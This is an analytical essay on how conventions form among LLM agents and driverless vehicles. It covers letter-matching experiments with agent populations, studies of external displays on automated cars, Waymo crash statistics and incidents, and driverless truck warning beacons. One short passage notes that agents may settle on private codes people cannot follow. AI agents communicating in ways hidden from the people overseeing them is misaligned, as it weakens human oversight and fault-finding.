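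Language models can form conventions too. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, set up groups of 24 agents that all ran on the same model. In each round, two randomly chosen agents each picked one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent had a record of its last five interactions, but its instructions didn't mention that it was part of a group, and nothing rewarded the group for agreeing.

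The researchers tested four models, and groups running on each one came to use a single letter. This took about 15 rounds with three of the models and longer with the oldest, Llama 2. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement, as did groups that could choose from 26 letters.

Interaction between the agents made one letter more likely to win. When the only options were Q and M, agents running on Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8% of the time in their first interaction, which is statistically indistinguishable from a coin toss. By their third interaction they chose it 56% of the time, and groups then tended to settle on M. Testing the agents one at a time would not have revealed this preference.

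Ashery and colleagues then added committed agents, which always used the other letter, to groups that had already agreed on one. In experiments with people, a committed minority has needed to make up about 25% of a group to overturn a convention. Among the language models, the share ranged from 2%, or about one agent in a group of 48, to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the group had started with. Groups running on Llama 3.1 abandoned their less favoured letter without any committed agents.

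These results partly support the argument that machines change too fast for early rules. Meta released Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 within about a year, and they differed greatly in how easily a few agents could change a group's convention. But the game was very simple, and the only penalty for a wrong letter was lost points. Every group also consisted of copies of one model, so the experiment can't show what happens when agents from different makers meet, or when people take part.

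A fleet of driverless cars resembles a committed minority in that the cars keep following their software whatever pedestrians do. If the 25% figure for people also applied on the street, a maker that ran a quarter of the cars in a town could change a local habit by itself. It might replace a bad habit, or impose one that suited only its own cars.

Conventions that agents form among themselves may also be unreadable to people. The letter game did not reward agents for choosing something a person would understand, and the agents that learned Hanabi together also ended up with a private code. A travel company's agents and a hotel chain's agents might settle on abbreviations that work well for both, but that the owner of a small booking site couldn't follow when something went wrong. Good conventions are therefore more likely to emerge through use on pavements, where people take part in most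 encounters, than in exchanges between software agents.

### Waiting also selects a convention

Supporters of early agreement object that waiting favours the largest maker, because bystanders learn the signals they see most often, and those will usually be that maker's. Arthur cites the economist Alfred Marshall, who thought that a market with increasing returns would go to "whichever firm first gets a good start". Blind pedestrians, rival makers and city authorities would have had no say in the choice of signals, and might find it too late to object.

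Competition between signals can also delay the benefits of having a signal at all. In a model by Rysman, companies in a very competitive market may prefer to use a different standard from their rivals, even though a shared one would attract more customers. Consumers then put off adopting either standard, and eliminating one of them is one way to end the delay.

Supporters of waiting can reply that the largest maker would also have the most influence over an early formal standard, and that official approval would make its choice harder to replace. Approval doesn't always protect a standard, since ISO's network protocols had it and still lost to TCP/IP. But a company that merely has the most robots on the street can lose its lead to a better design, as Sony did.

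Those who favour waiting can also propose interim measures for regulators. A city could learn which signals confuse people by requiring makers to report near misses. It could also approve new signals only for trials with a fixed end date, which would limit how far any one maker's signal spreads before there is evidence about it.

This reply is more convincing for web agents, whose operators can change a format fairly easily, than for signals that the public has to learn. In the example of the two robot sounds, the first three makers had a one in four chance of all preferring the same sound, which would have decided the convention. A regulator who wanted to wait for better evidence would have to start limiting either sound's early lead before the third maker arrived.

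## Do lights and displays tell people more than a car's movement does?

A new signal is worth a trial only if it might give people information they can't already see. Supporters of common signals think it can, while people who want machines to copy human drivers think a car's movement already shows most of what others need to know. Researchers have tested this with external human-machine interfaces (eHMIs), which are lights, displays or sounds on the outside of an automated vehicle, meant for other road users.

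### Cars that seem to have no driver

In 2015, a driver at Stanford University wore a car-seat costume so that an electric Volkswagen seemed to be driving itself. For *Ghost Driver* (2016), Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues filmed how 67 pedestrians and cyclists on the campus responded, and interviewed 30 people. The car had roof sensors and "Stanford Autonomous Car" stickers, but no light or display for communicating with people outside. Of those interviewed, 24 noticed that no driver was visible and 26 believed that the car was driving itself.

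On the second day, the driver approached faster, stopped later and briefly set off again just as a pedestrian was about to cross. Some people hesitated or slowed down, but only two of the 67 clearly avoided walking in front of the car, both on that day. Rothenbücher and colleagues suggested that people coped because they already cross at night, when they can't see the driver. They concluded that designers may not need special lights to replace a driver's gaze.

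The study was exploratory and did not compare the car with an ordinary one. Even if the 67 people were a random sample, the true share of people who avoid such a car could be from under 1% to about 10%. People on a Silicon Valley campus may also be unusually relaxed about automation. At the main site, a car-park exit, pedestrians had right of way.

*Eye Contact Between Pedestrians and Drivers* (2019) reports a different result. Researchers fitted a dummy steering wheel to a right-hand-drive car so that the person behind it seemed to be the driver. Many pedestrians said they would not cross in front of a driverless car because nothing confirmed that it had seen them, but most were willing to cross when the apparent driver made eye contact. The results may differ partly because the Stanford team filmed what people did, whereas these pedestrians said what they would do.

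A team at the University of Nottingham used a seat costume to compare displays. Large, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *On face value*, tried three on a Nissan Leaf:

- an animated face that smiled, with a speech bubble saying "I am giving way";
- a picture of a car with the words "giving way";
- a strip of light on which a moving "eye" blinked.

The researchers also drove the car with no display. They filmed 520 pedestrians and received 64 survey responses. Of the 43 respondents who had been waiting to cross, 37 crossed in front of the car. Only 17 had noticed the display before deciding, and ten said it had influenced them. When asked what information had mattered most, respondents gave the car's speed, distance or position in about 80% of answers and the display in 16%.

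Visibility may explain part of this result. If the ten people whom the display influenced were all among the 17 who saw it in time, it influenced more than half of those 17. The design mattered too, since 15 of 23 people found the face clear but 15 of 18 found the blinking eye unclear. The car also drove cautiously, gave way to everyone and met most pedestrians at marked crossings, so a display could tell them little more.

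People still wanted signals. When asked what they would expect a future driverless car to communicate, most respondents named gestures, lights, sounds or something similar, although the most common single answer was speed or behaviour. According to *I, AV*, a preliminary report by Large, Hallewell and colleagues (2023), some pedestrians gestured to the apparently empty car, seemingly to thank it or to show that they wanted to cross.

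### Where 620 publications agree and disagree

Tran, Dey and Tomitsch (2026), in *Rethinking External Communication of Autonomous Vehicles*, reviewed 620 publications from 2014 to 2025. Pedestrians featured in 424 of them and cyclists in only 51. The review counted these kinds of interface:

| Kind of interface | Publications |
|---|---|
| Lights | 163 |
| Displays | 153 |
| Human-like features, such as eyes | 47 |
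| Sounds | 44 |
| Projections onto the road | 37 |
| Devices that pedestrians carry or wear | 27 |
| Roadside devices | 15 |
| Systems that link several interfaces | 13 |
| Moving parts, such as mechanical arms | 7 |

These counts show what interested researchers, which is not necessarily what works. Tran and colleagues considered combining the results into an overall estimate of the benefit, but decided against it because studies often used the same name for different measures and some didn't report effect sizes.

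A comparison of 55 earlier reviews and taxonomies shows that they broadly agree that pedestrians and automated vehicles need some way to communicate, and that movement works very well but can't resolve every ambiguity. They also agree that messages should be easy to understand and describe what the vehicle is doing, without telling people what to do.

There is disagreement about whether a driverless car needs to communicate through anything beyond its movement, and about which kind of signal is best. Lights need no translation, but people have to learn what they mean. Text is clearer to people who can read the language. Bad weather can obscure a display, and noise can drown out a sound.

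Joost de Winter and Dimitra Dodou, whose review Tran and colleagues summarise, set out the arguments on both sides. The case against external interfaces is that:

- people mostly judge a vehicle by its movement, so a missing driver leaves no gap to fill;
- the variety of designs creates dilemmas that nobody can resolve;
- displays compete for pedestrians' limited attention, which can lead to confusion and over-reliance.

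The case in favour is that external interfaces:

- can add to what movement shows, so that automated cars communicate better than human drivers do;
- are something road users want and accept;
- can convey more than "stop" or "go", for instance that software is driving;
- can replace eye contact;
- can correct people who misread a car's movement.

The Nottingham survey supports the claim that people want displays, but displays may still make little difference to how people cross. The argument that pedestrians already get enough information from a car's movement is strongest at a marked crossing, where a car that slows down is almost certainly giving way. It is weaker when a pedestrian can't tell whether a car is slowing to let them cross or to let a passenger out.

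Tran and colleagues think it is better to ask which signals help, whom they help and when. They compare the dispute to one over audible signals for blind people at pedestrian crossings. When these were new, even the main organisations of blind people in the United States disagreed about whether they were necessary. Over time the debate shifted to which junctions should have them and what form they should take.

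### One light for pedestrians, drivers and cyclists

Most of the evidence in favour of displays comes from virtual reality. *eHMI for All* (Colley, Kopp and colleagues, 2026) tested whether one signal could serve three kinds of road user. Forty people wearing headsets each walked across a road, turned left at a junction using a steering wheel and pedals, and rode a stationary bicycle past cars about to turn across their path.

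Each participant went through 18 scenes. In half of them, the automated car had a cyan band of light on all four sides that pulsed when the car was giving way. Some scenes added people standing at the roadside, and others added a cyclist or pedestrian who crossed the participant's path.

People gave better ratings on average when the car had the light:

| Rating | Without light | With light |
|---|---|---|
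| Mental demand (1 to 20, lower is better) | 10.2 | 7.8 |
| Perceived safety (−3 to 3) | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| Understanding of the car (1 to 5) | 3.1 | 3.9 |

Road users' behaviour changed less consistently. Drivers entered the junction about 1.3 seconds sooner with the light, and cyclists entered it about 1.4 seconds later. The light had no statistically significant effect on when pedestrians stepped into the road or on how long they took overall.

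Colley and colleagues conclude that a single design can work for all three groups. The ratings support this, since the light's benefit didn't differ significantly between groups on any measure except usability, where the pattern also depended on distractions. The timings support it less. In two of the three kinds of scene, cyclists looked at the automated cars more when the cars had the light, which may have slowed the cyclists down. They could have been distracted or careful.

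The participants were 21 to 30 years old and mostly students, and the automated car always gave way. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about real contests over who goes first. Some participants complained that the light came on too late to help. Colley and colleagues recommend that signals start three to five seconds before the car arrives.

### Deaf and hard-of-hearing pedestrians

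People who can't hear an approaching car depend more on what they can see, so they might gain more from a display. In *Towards Inclusive External Human-Machine Interface*, Xu, Hajiseyedjavadi and colleagues (2026) first held two focus groups, in which six deaf or hard-of-hearing people and six specialists discussed videos of six designs. The researchers then tested the most popular ideas in virtual reality with 16 deaf or hard-of-hearing people and 16 hearing people.

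The automated car showed no message, a pulsing light, a pulsing light with the word "slowing" or "stopped", or a pulsing light with a figure that stood while the car slowed and walked after it had stopped. In half the trials, a voice also announced that the car was slowing and then that it had stopped. Each person crossed 16 times.

Without a visual message, people stepped into the road an average of 7.1 seconds after the car began to slow. This fell to 6.4 seconds with the light alone, and to 6.0 or 6.1 when the car added text or a figure. The voice improved ratings of trust and safety but had no significant effect on how soon people stepped out.

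The visual messages made people feel safer, especially those who were deaf or hard of hearing. On a scale from −3 to 3, deaf and hard-of-hearing people's average rating rose from −0.1 without a visual message to 2.1 with the light and figure. Hearing people's average rose from 0.6 to about 2.

Deaf and hard-of-hearing participants also looked at the car longer, 5.0 seconds against 3.3. They were 20 years older on average, so age may explain some of this, though Xu and colleagues treat it as a difference between the groups. Thirteen of them wore hearing aids or implants during the test, as they normally would outdoors, so the results for the voice don't show how people who hear no speech would respond.

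The focus groups wanted cars to combine several kinds of signal, since colour-blind people can't rely on colour alone and blind people can't see a display at all. Speech could help blind pedestrians, but the virtual street had only light background noise, and *Exploring the Impacts of Background Noise on Auditory Stimuli of Audio-Visual eHMIs* (2026) warns that loud surroundings can mask a car's message.

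### Why displays do better in virtual reality

People in these experiments knew to look for a signal. Before each scene with the light, Colley's participants read that it would blink as soon as the car intended to let them cross, although the paper's main text says nobody had explained the signal. People on the Nottingham campus had no such instructions, and 25 of the 43 waiting to cross didn't realise the car had a display until after they decided to go.

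The signals in Xu's experiment were also never wrong. Participants had heard that either kind of car might stop, but the automated car always did and the human-driven cars never did, so stepping out sooner was always safe. On a real street, quicker decisions are an improvement only if people still wait for the cars that don't stop.

Virtual streets leave out much of what makes crossing difficult. Large and colleagues point out that in most such studies one pedestrian faces one car, and the pedestrian isn't in a hurry or trying to see past a van in the rain. Because a mistake in a headset can't injure anyone, participants may trust a new light sooner than they would on a real street.

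Physical trials have their own weaknesses. *Pedestrian and Passenger Interaction with Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) describes a trial in which people were more willing to cross when the car had a display and drove slowly, but the pedestrians never crossed in front of it. Tran and colleagues note that physical trials often rely on opinions, while laboratory studies can measure reaction times precisely. Some benefits may therefore be too small for a short street trial to detect. Virtual reality studies can show that people are able to use a signal, but not how often they will notice it or whether it prevents collisions.

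### Status, intention and instructions

A car can communicate four rather different things, and each leaves the pedestrian with something to work out:

| Message | Example | What the pedestrian still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Software is driving | A steady turquoise lamp | Whether the car will stop |
| The car has detected someone | A light that points towards the pedestrian | Whether the car will stop for them |
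| The car is giving way | A pulsing band, or the words "giving way" | Whether the rest of the road is clear |
| The pedestrian should cross | The word "cross" | Whether the car's advice is sound |

A status lamp, as in the first row, mainly signals that there is no point looking for a driver's face. In Xu's experiment, the automated car had such a lamp on its windscreen in every condition, including the one without a message, so people's quicker decisions came from the other signals, which showed what the car was doing. If that holds on real streets, a lamp showing only that software is driving will do little to help people cross.

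A status lamp might also encourage people to take advantage of the car. Large and colleagues cite street trials in which pedestrians played with an apparently driverless car to test its sensors. The lamp could still help the police or someone reporting a fault.

Pedestrians often say they want to know whether a car has seen them, but Xu's focus groups ranked a light that signals detection last of the six designs. It also scored worst on trust and perceived safety. Only 12 people rated it, from a video, so a better version might do well. Even then, it wouldn't tell pedestrians whether the car will stop, because a car can detect someone and still be unable to stop in time.

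Displays that tell pedestrians what to do are the most controversial. A car that tells someone to cross can't guarantee that a motorcyclist in the next lane will stop, and a second pedestrian may think the message is for them. Participants in Xu's focus groups worried about who would be liable. Large and colleagues note that the Highway Code already tells British drivers not to wave people across.

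Yet people sometimes prefer instructions. In *Teaching Cars How to Speak Human*, a doctoral dissertation at Delft University of Technology, Wesseling (2025) surveyed people in China, Germany and the United States. All three groups preferred messages from the pedestrian's point of view. "You can cross" is easier to act on than "I am stopping" because the pedestrian doesn't have to work out whether it is safe to cross. But a careful person checks the other lane while working that out, so carmakers have good reason not to follow this preference.

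Descriptions can be hard to tell from instructions. Xu and colleagues tried to avoid telling people to cross, but their car showed a walking figure once it had stopped. Anyone used to pedestrian lights could easily read that as permission to cross.

### Wrong signals, crowds and repeated encounters

Displays could do most harm when people trust them too much. A car might signal that it is giving way and then keep moving because a sensor has failed, or because it was giving way to someone else. Only 14 of the publications that Tran and colleagues reviewed dealt with problems such as faults, misleading signals and excessive trust, although others studied how people respond when a signal contradicts a car's movement.

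Suppose 100,000 people each meet a car that isn't going to stop. Without a display, 20 of them misread its movement and step out. Now add a display that occasionally shows "giving way" by mistake. If everyone checks both the display and the movement, only five step out, but if everyone trusts the display alone, 100 do. If a quarter of people trust the display alone and the rest check both, about 29 step out, which is more than the 20 without a display. In this example, the display improves safety only if fewer than about 16% of people trust it alone.

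These figures are invented, but they show why an average improvement in trust can be misleading. Trusting a display too much could make people less safe, even if the display is nearly always right.

Signals can also be misread when several people face the same car. A light band on all four sides is visible to everyone, so a cyclist might see a message meant for a pedestrian and expect the car to give way to the cyclist. Tran and colleagues counted 43 publications on encounters with several pedestrians or vehicles, and 13 on how to direct a signal at one person. The Nottingham car was designed to avoid this confusion by showing its message on the side where someone was waiting, and alternating between sides when there were people on both. A person who glanced at the wrong moment could have missed the message.

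It is unclear whether signals become more or less useful as people get used to them. Pedestrians might learn how driverless cars move and stop needing displays, or they might learn to watch the display and pay less attention to the car. Tran and colleagues found 13 publications on familiarity and exposure. Colley and colleagues saw no significant change over their 18 scenes, but these were about half a minute each in a single session, while habits on the street form over months.

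### How far do preferences differ between countries?

Wesseling's surveys and experiments support a design that is partly shared across countries. In the survey, people in Germany and the United States consistently favoured displays on the car, while Chinese participants were keener on augmented reality and on assistants in wearable devices. But displays, augmented reality and roadside devices were the three most trusted options overall.

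In later virtual-reality experiments in China and Germany, people in both countries found designs based on familiar traffic signs and road markings more intuitive than designs that relied on supposedly innate reactions. Pedestrians preferred symbols like those on traffic signs, while drivers preferred ones like road markings. This difference is in some tension with Colley's conclusion that one signal can serve everyone, although Colley's team tested only one design and so couldn't show whether separate designs would work better.

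However, these designs didn't affect people's decisions or how long they looked at the car. Wesseling found cultural differences mostly in what people like, which matters less for safety than whether they cross at the right moment. Wesseling proposes that makers use the same equipment everywhere and adapt the messages through software. Like driving styles learned from local data, the adapted messages would suit residents better than visitors.

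Wesseling also suggests keeping the display off when the car's ordinary cues are clear, showing a symbol when they are ambiguous, and adding a sound when there is danger. This would avoid distracting people unnecessarily, as long as the car can identify which situations pedestrians find ambiguous.

### What survives on public roads

Researchers and carmakers have proposed far more signals than are used on the road. Tran and colleagues found 29 concept designs for cars, including smiling grilles, crossings projected onto the road and a laser that spelled out "Stop!". They found only ten interfaces or signalling approaches on passenger vehicles in use, and most companies had chosen simple lights or sounds.

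In 2020 Waymo fitted its cars with a dome of lights on the roof that helped riders find the right vehicle. By 2023 the dome could also display symbols about pedestrians crossing and passengers getting in or out, and warn cyclists that a door was about to open. The door warning adds information, because a parked car's movement gives no sign that somebody inside is reaching for the handle.

Other companies depend less on lights and displays. The Chinese operators Baidu Apollo and Pony.ai rely mainly on how their cars move, and Tran and colleagues found no documentation of a widely used external interface for either. Zoox uses coloured lights and ordinary indicators. Regulators have narrowed the choice further, concentrating mainly on lamps that show when software is driving. One United Nations regulation also requires symbols that vehicles project onto the road to be white.

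Tran and colleagues see this narrowing as a useful filter that leaves simple, safe signals, but it is weak evidence that those signals work best. A lamp is cheap, withstands a car wash and fits existing lighting rules, whereas a display that shows what a car is about to do may break those rules. The filter could therefore remove the messages that help pedestrians most and keep a status lamp that helps them little.

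### A trial that could settle the question

Months-long trials of real driverless cars from several makers could resolve much of this dispute. Tran and colleagues found only ten publications set in places where automated vehicles already operated or were undergoing road tests. Researchers could turn off the displays on a random selection of cars each day, while all the cars drove the same streets with the same software. Any difference in how people crossed would be due to the displays.

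Roughly 400 crossings with a display and 400 without would probably be enough to detect a half-second difference in how long people wait, if crossing times vary about as much as in Xu's experiment. Effects on safety would take far more crossings to detect. If one crossing in a thousand leads to a near miss, a trial with 520 pedestrians, like the one in Nottingham, would probably not record any. Researchers would need about 47,000 crossings in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that displays halve the rate.

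The trial should include unmarked crossings and busy junctions, where movement is most likely to be ambiguous, and enough disabled people to show whether they benefit. It should also record what people do when a car doesn't give way, which the virtual-reality experiments left out.

Researchers could test the case for common signals by comparing districts where all driverless cars use the same signal with districts where each car uses its maker's own. If people crossed equally well in both, a shared signal would be hard to justify. Researchers should also watch how people in each district cross in front of ordinary cars, since pedestrians who have learned to wait for a light may misjudge a human driver who slows down without one.

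## Do existing traffic rules and habits make driverless cars predictable?

If people judge a driverless car mainly by how it moves, the car has to move in ways they already understand. Waymo, a taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has tested this on a large scale on American streets.

On its safety website, Waymo compares its cars' crashes with those of human drivers. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. They had 82% fewer crashes that injured someone than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 93% fewer that injured a pedestrian.

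### How the comparison works

The comparison takes Waymo's crash data from reports the company must file with the federal government, and counts every crash in which anyone was hurt, whoever was at fault. For human drivers, it uses police records and mileage for passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo's taxis drive most, and raises the human figure because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police. Waymo had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers. Without the correction for unreported crashes, Waymo's rate would still be about 74% lower.

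According to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found that Waymo's cars crashed less than human drivers. Over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, they had 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police. Austin was the exception, with a higher rate for Waymo than for human drivers. Waymo's own figures show 84% fewer injury crashes there, but they run to mid-2026 and leave out crashes that only damage property.

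Waymo compares its cars with average human drivers, so the 82% figure doesn't show whether the cars meet Britain's stricter "careful and competent" standard. In other research, Waymo has compared its software with a sober driver who is watching the road, but the company can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

A low crash rate doesn't show that other people can predict driverless cars. An encounter may end safely because everyone guessed correctly, or because someone guessed wrong and the car braked in time. Suppose other road users misjudge a human driver once in 10,000 encounters, and one misjudgement in 100 ends in a crash, which makes one crash per million encounters. Now suppose they misjudge a driverless car five times as often, but it reacts so well that only one misjudgement in 2,500 ends in a crash. The driverless car would crash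 once per five million encounters, 80% less often than the human driver, even though people misjudge it more often.

### Crashes from behind

A driver who misjudges the car in front is likely to run into the back of it, so these crashes are a better guide to predictability than the total. Waymo breaks its injury crashes down by type:

| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Change |
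|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles colliding at a junction | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Vehicles colliding side to side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |

Front-to-rear crashes fell least. They make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, against about a sixth of those expected with human drivers.

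The table doesn't separate crashes in which a Waymo hit the car in front from those in which another car hit the Waymo. But the benchmark counts vehicles, and an ordinary front-to-rear crash involves one vehicle that hits and one that gets hit, so roughly 85 of the 169 expected cases would be vehicles hit from behind. If other drivers ran into the Waymo in nearly all of its 88 cases, people hit Waymos from behind about as often as they hit other vehicles, and the whole improvement would come from Waymos seldom hitting the car ahead.

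That would be mildly reassuring, because it would mean that the cars' braking doesn't surprise the drivers behind much more often than human braking does, but it would also mean that the cars are no easier to follow than human-driven ones. Many drivers who hit the car in front weren't looking at it, though, so even this measure is only weak evidence of whether they could have predicted what it would do.

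Hard braking and honking would be better evidence of how predictable driverless cars are, but Waymo's comparison covers only crashes. It does not count cases where a cyclist swerves round a hesitating Waymo without a collision.

### Closed lanes and police officers

Drivers face situations that painted lines and traffic lights don't cover. When road workers close a lane with cones, for example, drivers understand that the cones take priority over the lines. On 5 November 2026, three Waymos entered an active construction closure on Route 101 in California, according to the Associated Press article *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026).

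This was one of several such mistakes. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes repeated incursions into work zones and a widely shared clip of a Waymo trying to pass a police traffic break. In a traffic break, officers drive slowly across the lanes to hold everyone back, usually so that somebody can clear the road ahead. There may be no sign, but drivers who see a patrol car weaving with its lights on take it to mean "stay behind me". The officers have their backs to the traffic and depend on everyone in it understanding the manoeuvre the same way.

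On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling the cars an imminent hazard to public safety. KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* reports that the ban will stay in place until Waymo corrects the problems. In its second halt of the year, Waymo then stopped freeway driving everywhere, including in Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

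None of this conflicts with the 82% figure, which compares crashes on ordinary streets only. But road workers need to know that a car will stay out of the closed lane, and they can learn little about that from a low average crash rate across five cities.

### School buses, dark traffic lights and ambulances

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop sign out, because children may be about to cross. The rule is written down, nearly everyone knows it, and children rely on it. Yet schools in Austin reported 19 violations by Waymos, according to MotorBiscuit, and the federal road safety regulator opened an investigation. Waymo said a software update could fix the problem. The school district reported further violations after an update in November 2025, and Waymo formally recalled the software the next month.

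Traffic lights that lose power are a harder case because drivers have to work out the order among themselves. California's rule is that everyone must stop, and drivers then take turns. Waymo (2023) listed broken lights at major San Francisco junctions among the challenges its cars had met in the previous winter's storms, so the company knew of the problem well before December 2025. That month, a power cut darkened much of the city, and some Waymo cars stopped at junctions and held up traffic.

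Waymo explained afterwards that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and that they had passed through more than 7,000 dark lights that day. But the cars sometimes sent requests to remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go, and so many requests arrived at once that the answers came late. The company said it would give the cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively.

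The cars were hard to predict even though their software included the rule. A driver waiting at the junction saw a car arrive first, stop and not take its turn, but could not tell that it was waiting for an answer from someone in an office. Human drivers hesitate too, but because the cars in a fleet all depend on the same support staff, they can behave normally for months and then become puzzling all over the city on the same evening.

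Drivers are expected to clear a path for an ambulance, even if that means mounting the kerb or edging through a red light. In early March 2026 a Waymo blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin, according to thevergetoday.pages.dev's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries*, an unofficial copy of an article from The Verge. The article says such delays rarely appear in the data that companies must send to the federal government, which cover collisions. One case can't show how often driverless cars block ambulances, and the reporting rules make it hard for anyone outside the company to find out.

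### Why a very cautious car can be hard to predict

Waymo changed how its cars drive in 2025. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at the company, told The Wall Street Journal that it had been trying to make them "confidently assertive" (*Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, 2025). He said that overly passive cars disrupt traffic, and that Waymo could not have expanded in busy San Francisco without the change. Human Progress' extract of the article describes a regular passenger who had avoided taking Waymos downtown after spending several minutes stuck behind a double-parked car. She now finds that they drive as well as an Uber driver, and maybe better.

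An overly cautious car is hard to predict because other drivers expect it to do what most people would do. Suppose a car is waiting to join a main road where vehicles pass at random, ten a minute on average. Most people will pull out into a gap of six seconds, but the cautious car waits for ten. About 37% of gaps are long enough for a person and 19% are long enough for the car. On average, the car will let about one gap go by that a person would have taken before pulling out. The driver behind, expecting the car to take that gap, may glance left at the traffic, roll forward and hit it.

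The new style also drew complaints. WUKY's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025), a radio interview with the Journal's reporter, mentions abrupt lane changes and illegal U-turns. A pedestrian in San Francisco told the Journal about crossing in front of a Waymo that began to accelerate as soon as he was past its front. Many human drivers do the same, but it surprised him because he was used to Waymos that didn't. He guessed correctly that the company had changed the software.

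This is a problem for the second view, whose supporters expect a car that drives like a person to need no explanation. By 2025, San Franciscans had spent years learning how Waymos drive. Fleet-wide updates, which those supporters count as an advantage, can make that knowledge out of date overnight. SFist's *It's Not Your Imagination* (2025) noted that nobody outside Waymo knew how much of the cars' behaviour had changed. Waymo could publish a short notice before each such update with very little effort.

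People may also expect more of a machine than of a human driver. Michigan Public (2024) describes a passenger whose Waymo signalled left at a junction and then didn't turn. He said he did the same thing all the time but hadn't expected it from a robot. If others feel as he does, a car could copy human drivers perfectly and still surprise people wherever those drivers are careless.

### Should a car copy minor violations?

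One new habit SFist describes is starting to roll at a crossing when a pedestrian has nearly cleared the road. Most drivers do this, although it is technically against the rules.

The argument for having driverless cars copy common traffic violations is that other people expect them. If a van has stopped to unload on a narrow street, the drivers behind expect the car in front to cross the centre line and go round. A driverless car that stays behind the van will block the street, and somebody will eventually overtake both vehicles at once.

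However, a maker that programs its cars to break a rule makes that decision for thousands of cars, not just for one car on one street as a human driver does. It is also hard to hold anyone to account. MotorBiscuit reports that police officers who stopped a Waymo had no driver to ticket and could only file a notice with the company. A regulator that lets makers decide which laws people don't really expect drivers to follow also gives up much of its authority. Britain's draft principles would require vehicles to follow traffic law, with little obvious room for the exceptions people commonly make.

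When deciding whether a driverless car should copy a common traffic violation, it may help to ask who would be surprised if the car obeyed the rule. If it waited behind an unloading van, everyone behind it would be surprised, so there is a decent case for going round when the road is clear. If it waited for a pedestrian to reach the kerb, the driver behind would lose a second at most, and the pedestrian might drop something and turn back. Nobody relies on illegal U-turns either. By this test, a car should copy far fewer violations than an ordinary driver commits. It would be better still for legislators to write the useful exceptions into law, so that manufacturers don't have to guess.

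### Customs that differ between cities

Some traffic violations are customary in one city and unknown in another. In Pittsburgh, when a light turns green, drivers going straight often let the first oncoming car turn left ahead of them. This "Pittsburgh left" is against the rules, and not every driver allows it. A driverless car that sets off promptly on green may meet a car turning across its path, but one that always waits will confuse the driver behind it when no oncoming driver wants to turn.

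A sensible compromise is for the driverless car to watch for an oncoming car starting a Pittsburgh left and give way to it, but never take one itself. This keeps the car safe for both locals who expect the custom and visitors who don't know it. Locals would lose a little time when the driverless car is waiting to turn.

Waymo's figures suggest that the injury crash rate of its cars varies much less between cities than that of human drivers. The expected rate for human drivers ranges from 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco, while Waymo's ranges from 0.52 in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles. Crash rates can't show whether the cars drive in much the same way everywhere or adapt well to each place.

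Even less evidence is available for comparing makers. Other companies must also report crashes to the federal government, but calculating crash rates also requires mileage for each place. David Zuby of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, whom Waymo quotes on its website, hopes that other developers will publish as much as Waymo does. Until they do, a resident who has learned to predict one company's cars has no good evidence about how far that knowledge applies to another's.

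### A convention that a driverless truck cannot follow

Sometimes a machine can't follow the human convention. When a truck breaks down on an American road, the driver must turn on the hazard lights and, within ten minutes, put out warning devices, usually three reflective triangles, in front of and behind the truck. Drivers who see a triangle know that a stopped vehicle is ahead. A truck with nobody aboard has no one to put out the triangles.

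Aurora, which makes self-driving trucks, wanted to use flashing amber beacons mounted high on each side of the cab. FMCSA (2024), the federal regulator for trucks and buses, refused a joint application from Aurora and Waymo because they had not shown that beacons would be as safe as the required warning devices. Aurora sued. In October 2025 the regulator granted a three-month waiver, and Aurora said it would drop the case, according to CCJ's *FMCSA grants warning-device waiver to autonomous trucking company*.

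FMCSA's *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2026), a notice inviting comments on Aurora's next application, gives the results of those three months. Aurora ran 34 trucks for more than 500,000 miles. The beacons worked without faults, and no truck was involved in a collision while stopped and using them.

The trial's mileage is nearly irrelevant, because the beacons only matter when a truck has stopped. They were lit for just under ten hours in total, roughly 0.1% of the 9,000 hours or so it takes to drive 500,000 miles at 55 miles an hour. By the usual statistical limit, no collisions in ten hours is consistent with a true rate as high as one every three hours or so. The real rate is surely far lower, but the trial can't show that. It also had no comparison group of trucks using warning triangles. Aurora also submitted two studies from 2022, one by the Virginia Tech Transportation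 Institute with funding from Waymo and one of its own.

Truckers objected to letting some driverless trucks use beacons instead of triangles. The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association argued that the evidence didn't cover enough kinds of weather, light, traffic and road, as Cruz (2026) reports in *U.S. Approves Beacons Instead of Triangles for Certain Level 4 Autonomous Trucks*. Others worried that a bend, a hill or the truck's own trailer might hide the lights. The owner of a small fleet, in a comment that CDLLife published, pointed out that triangles need no power and stay visible if a truck's electrics fail completely.

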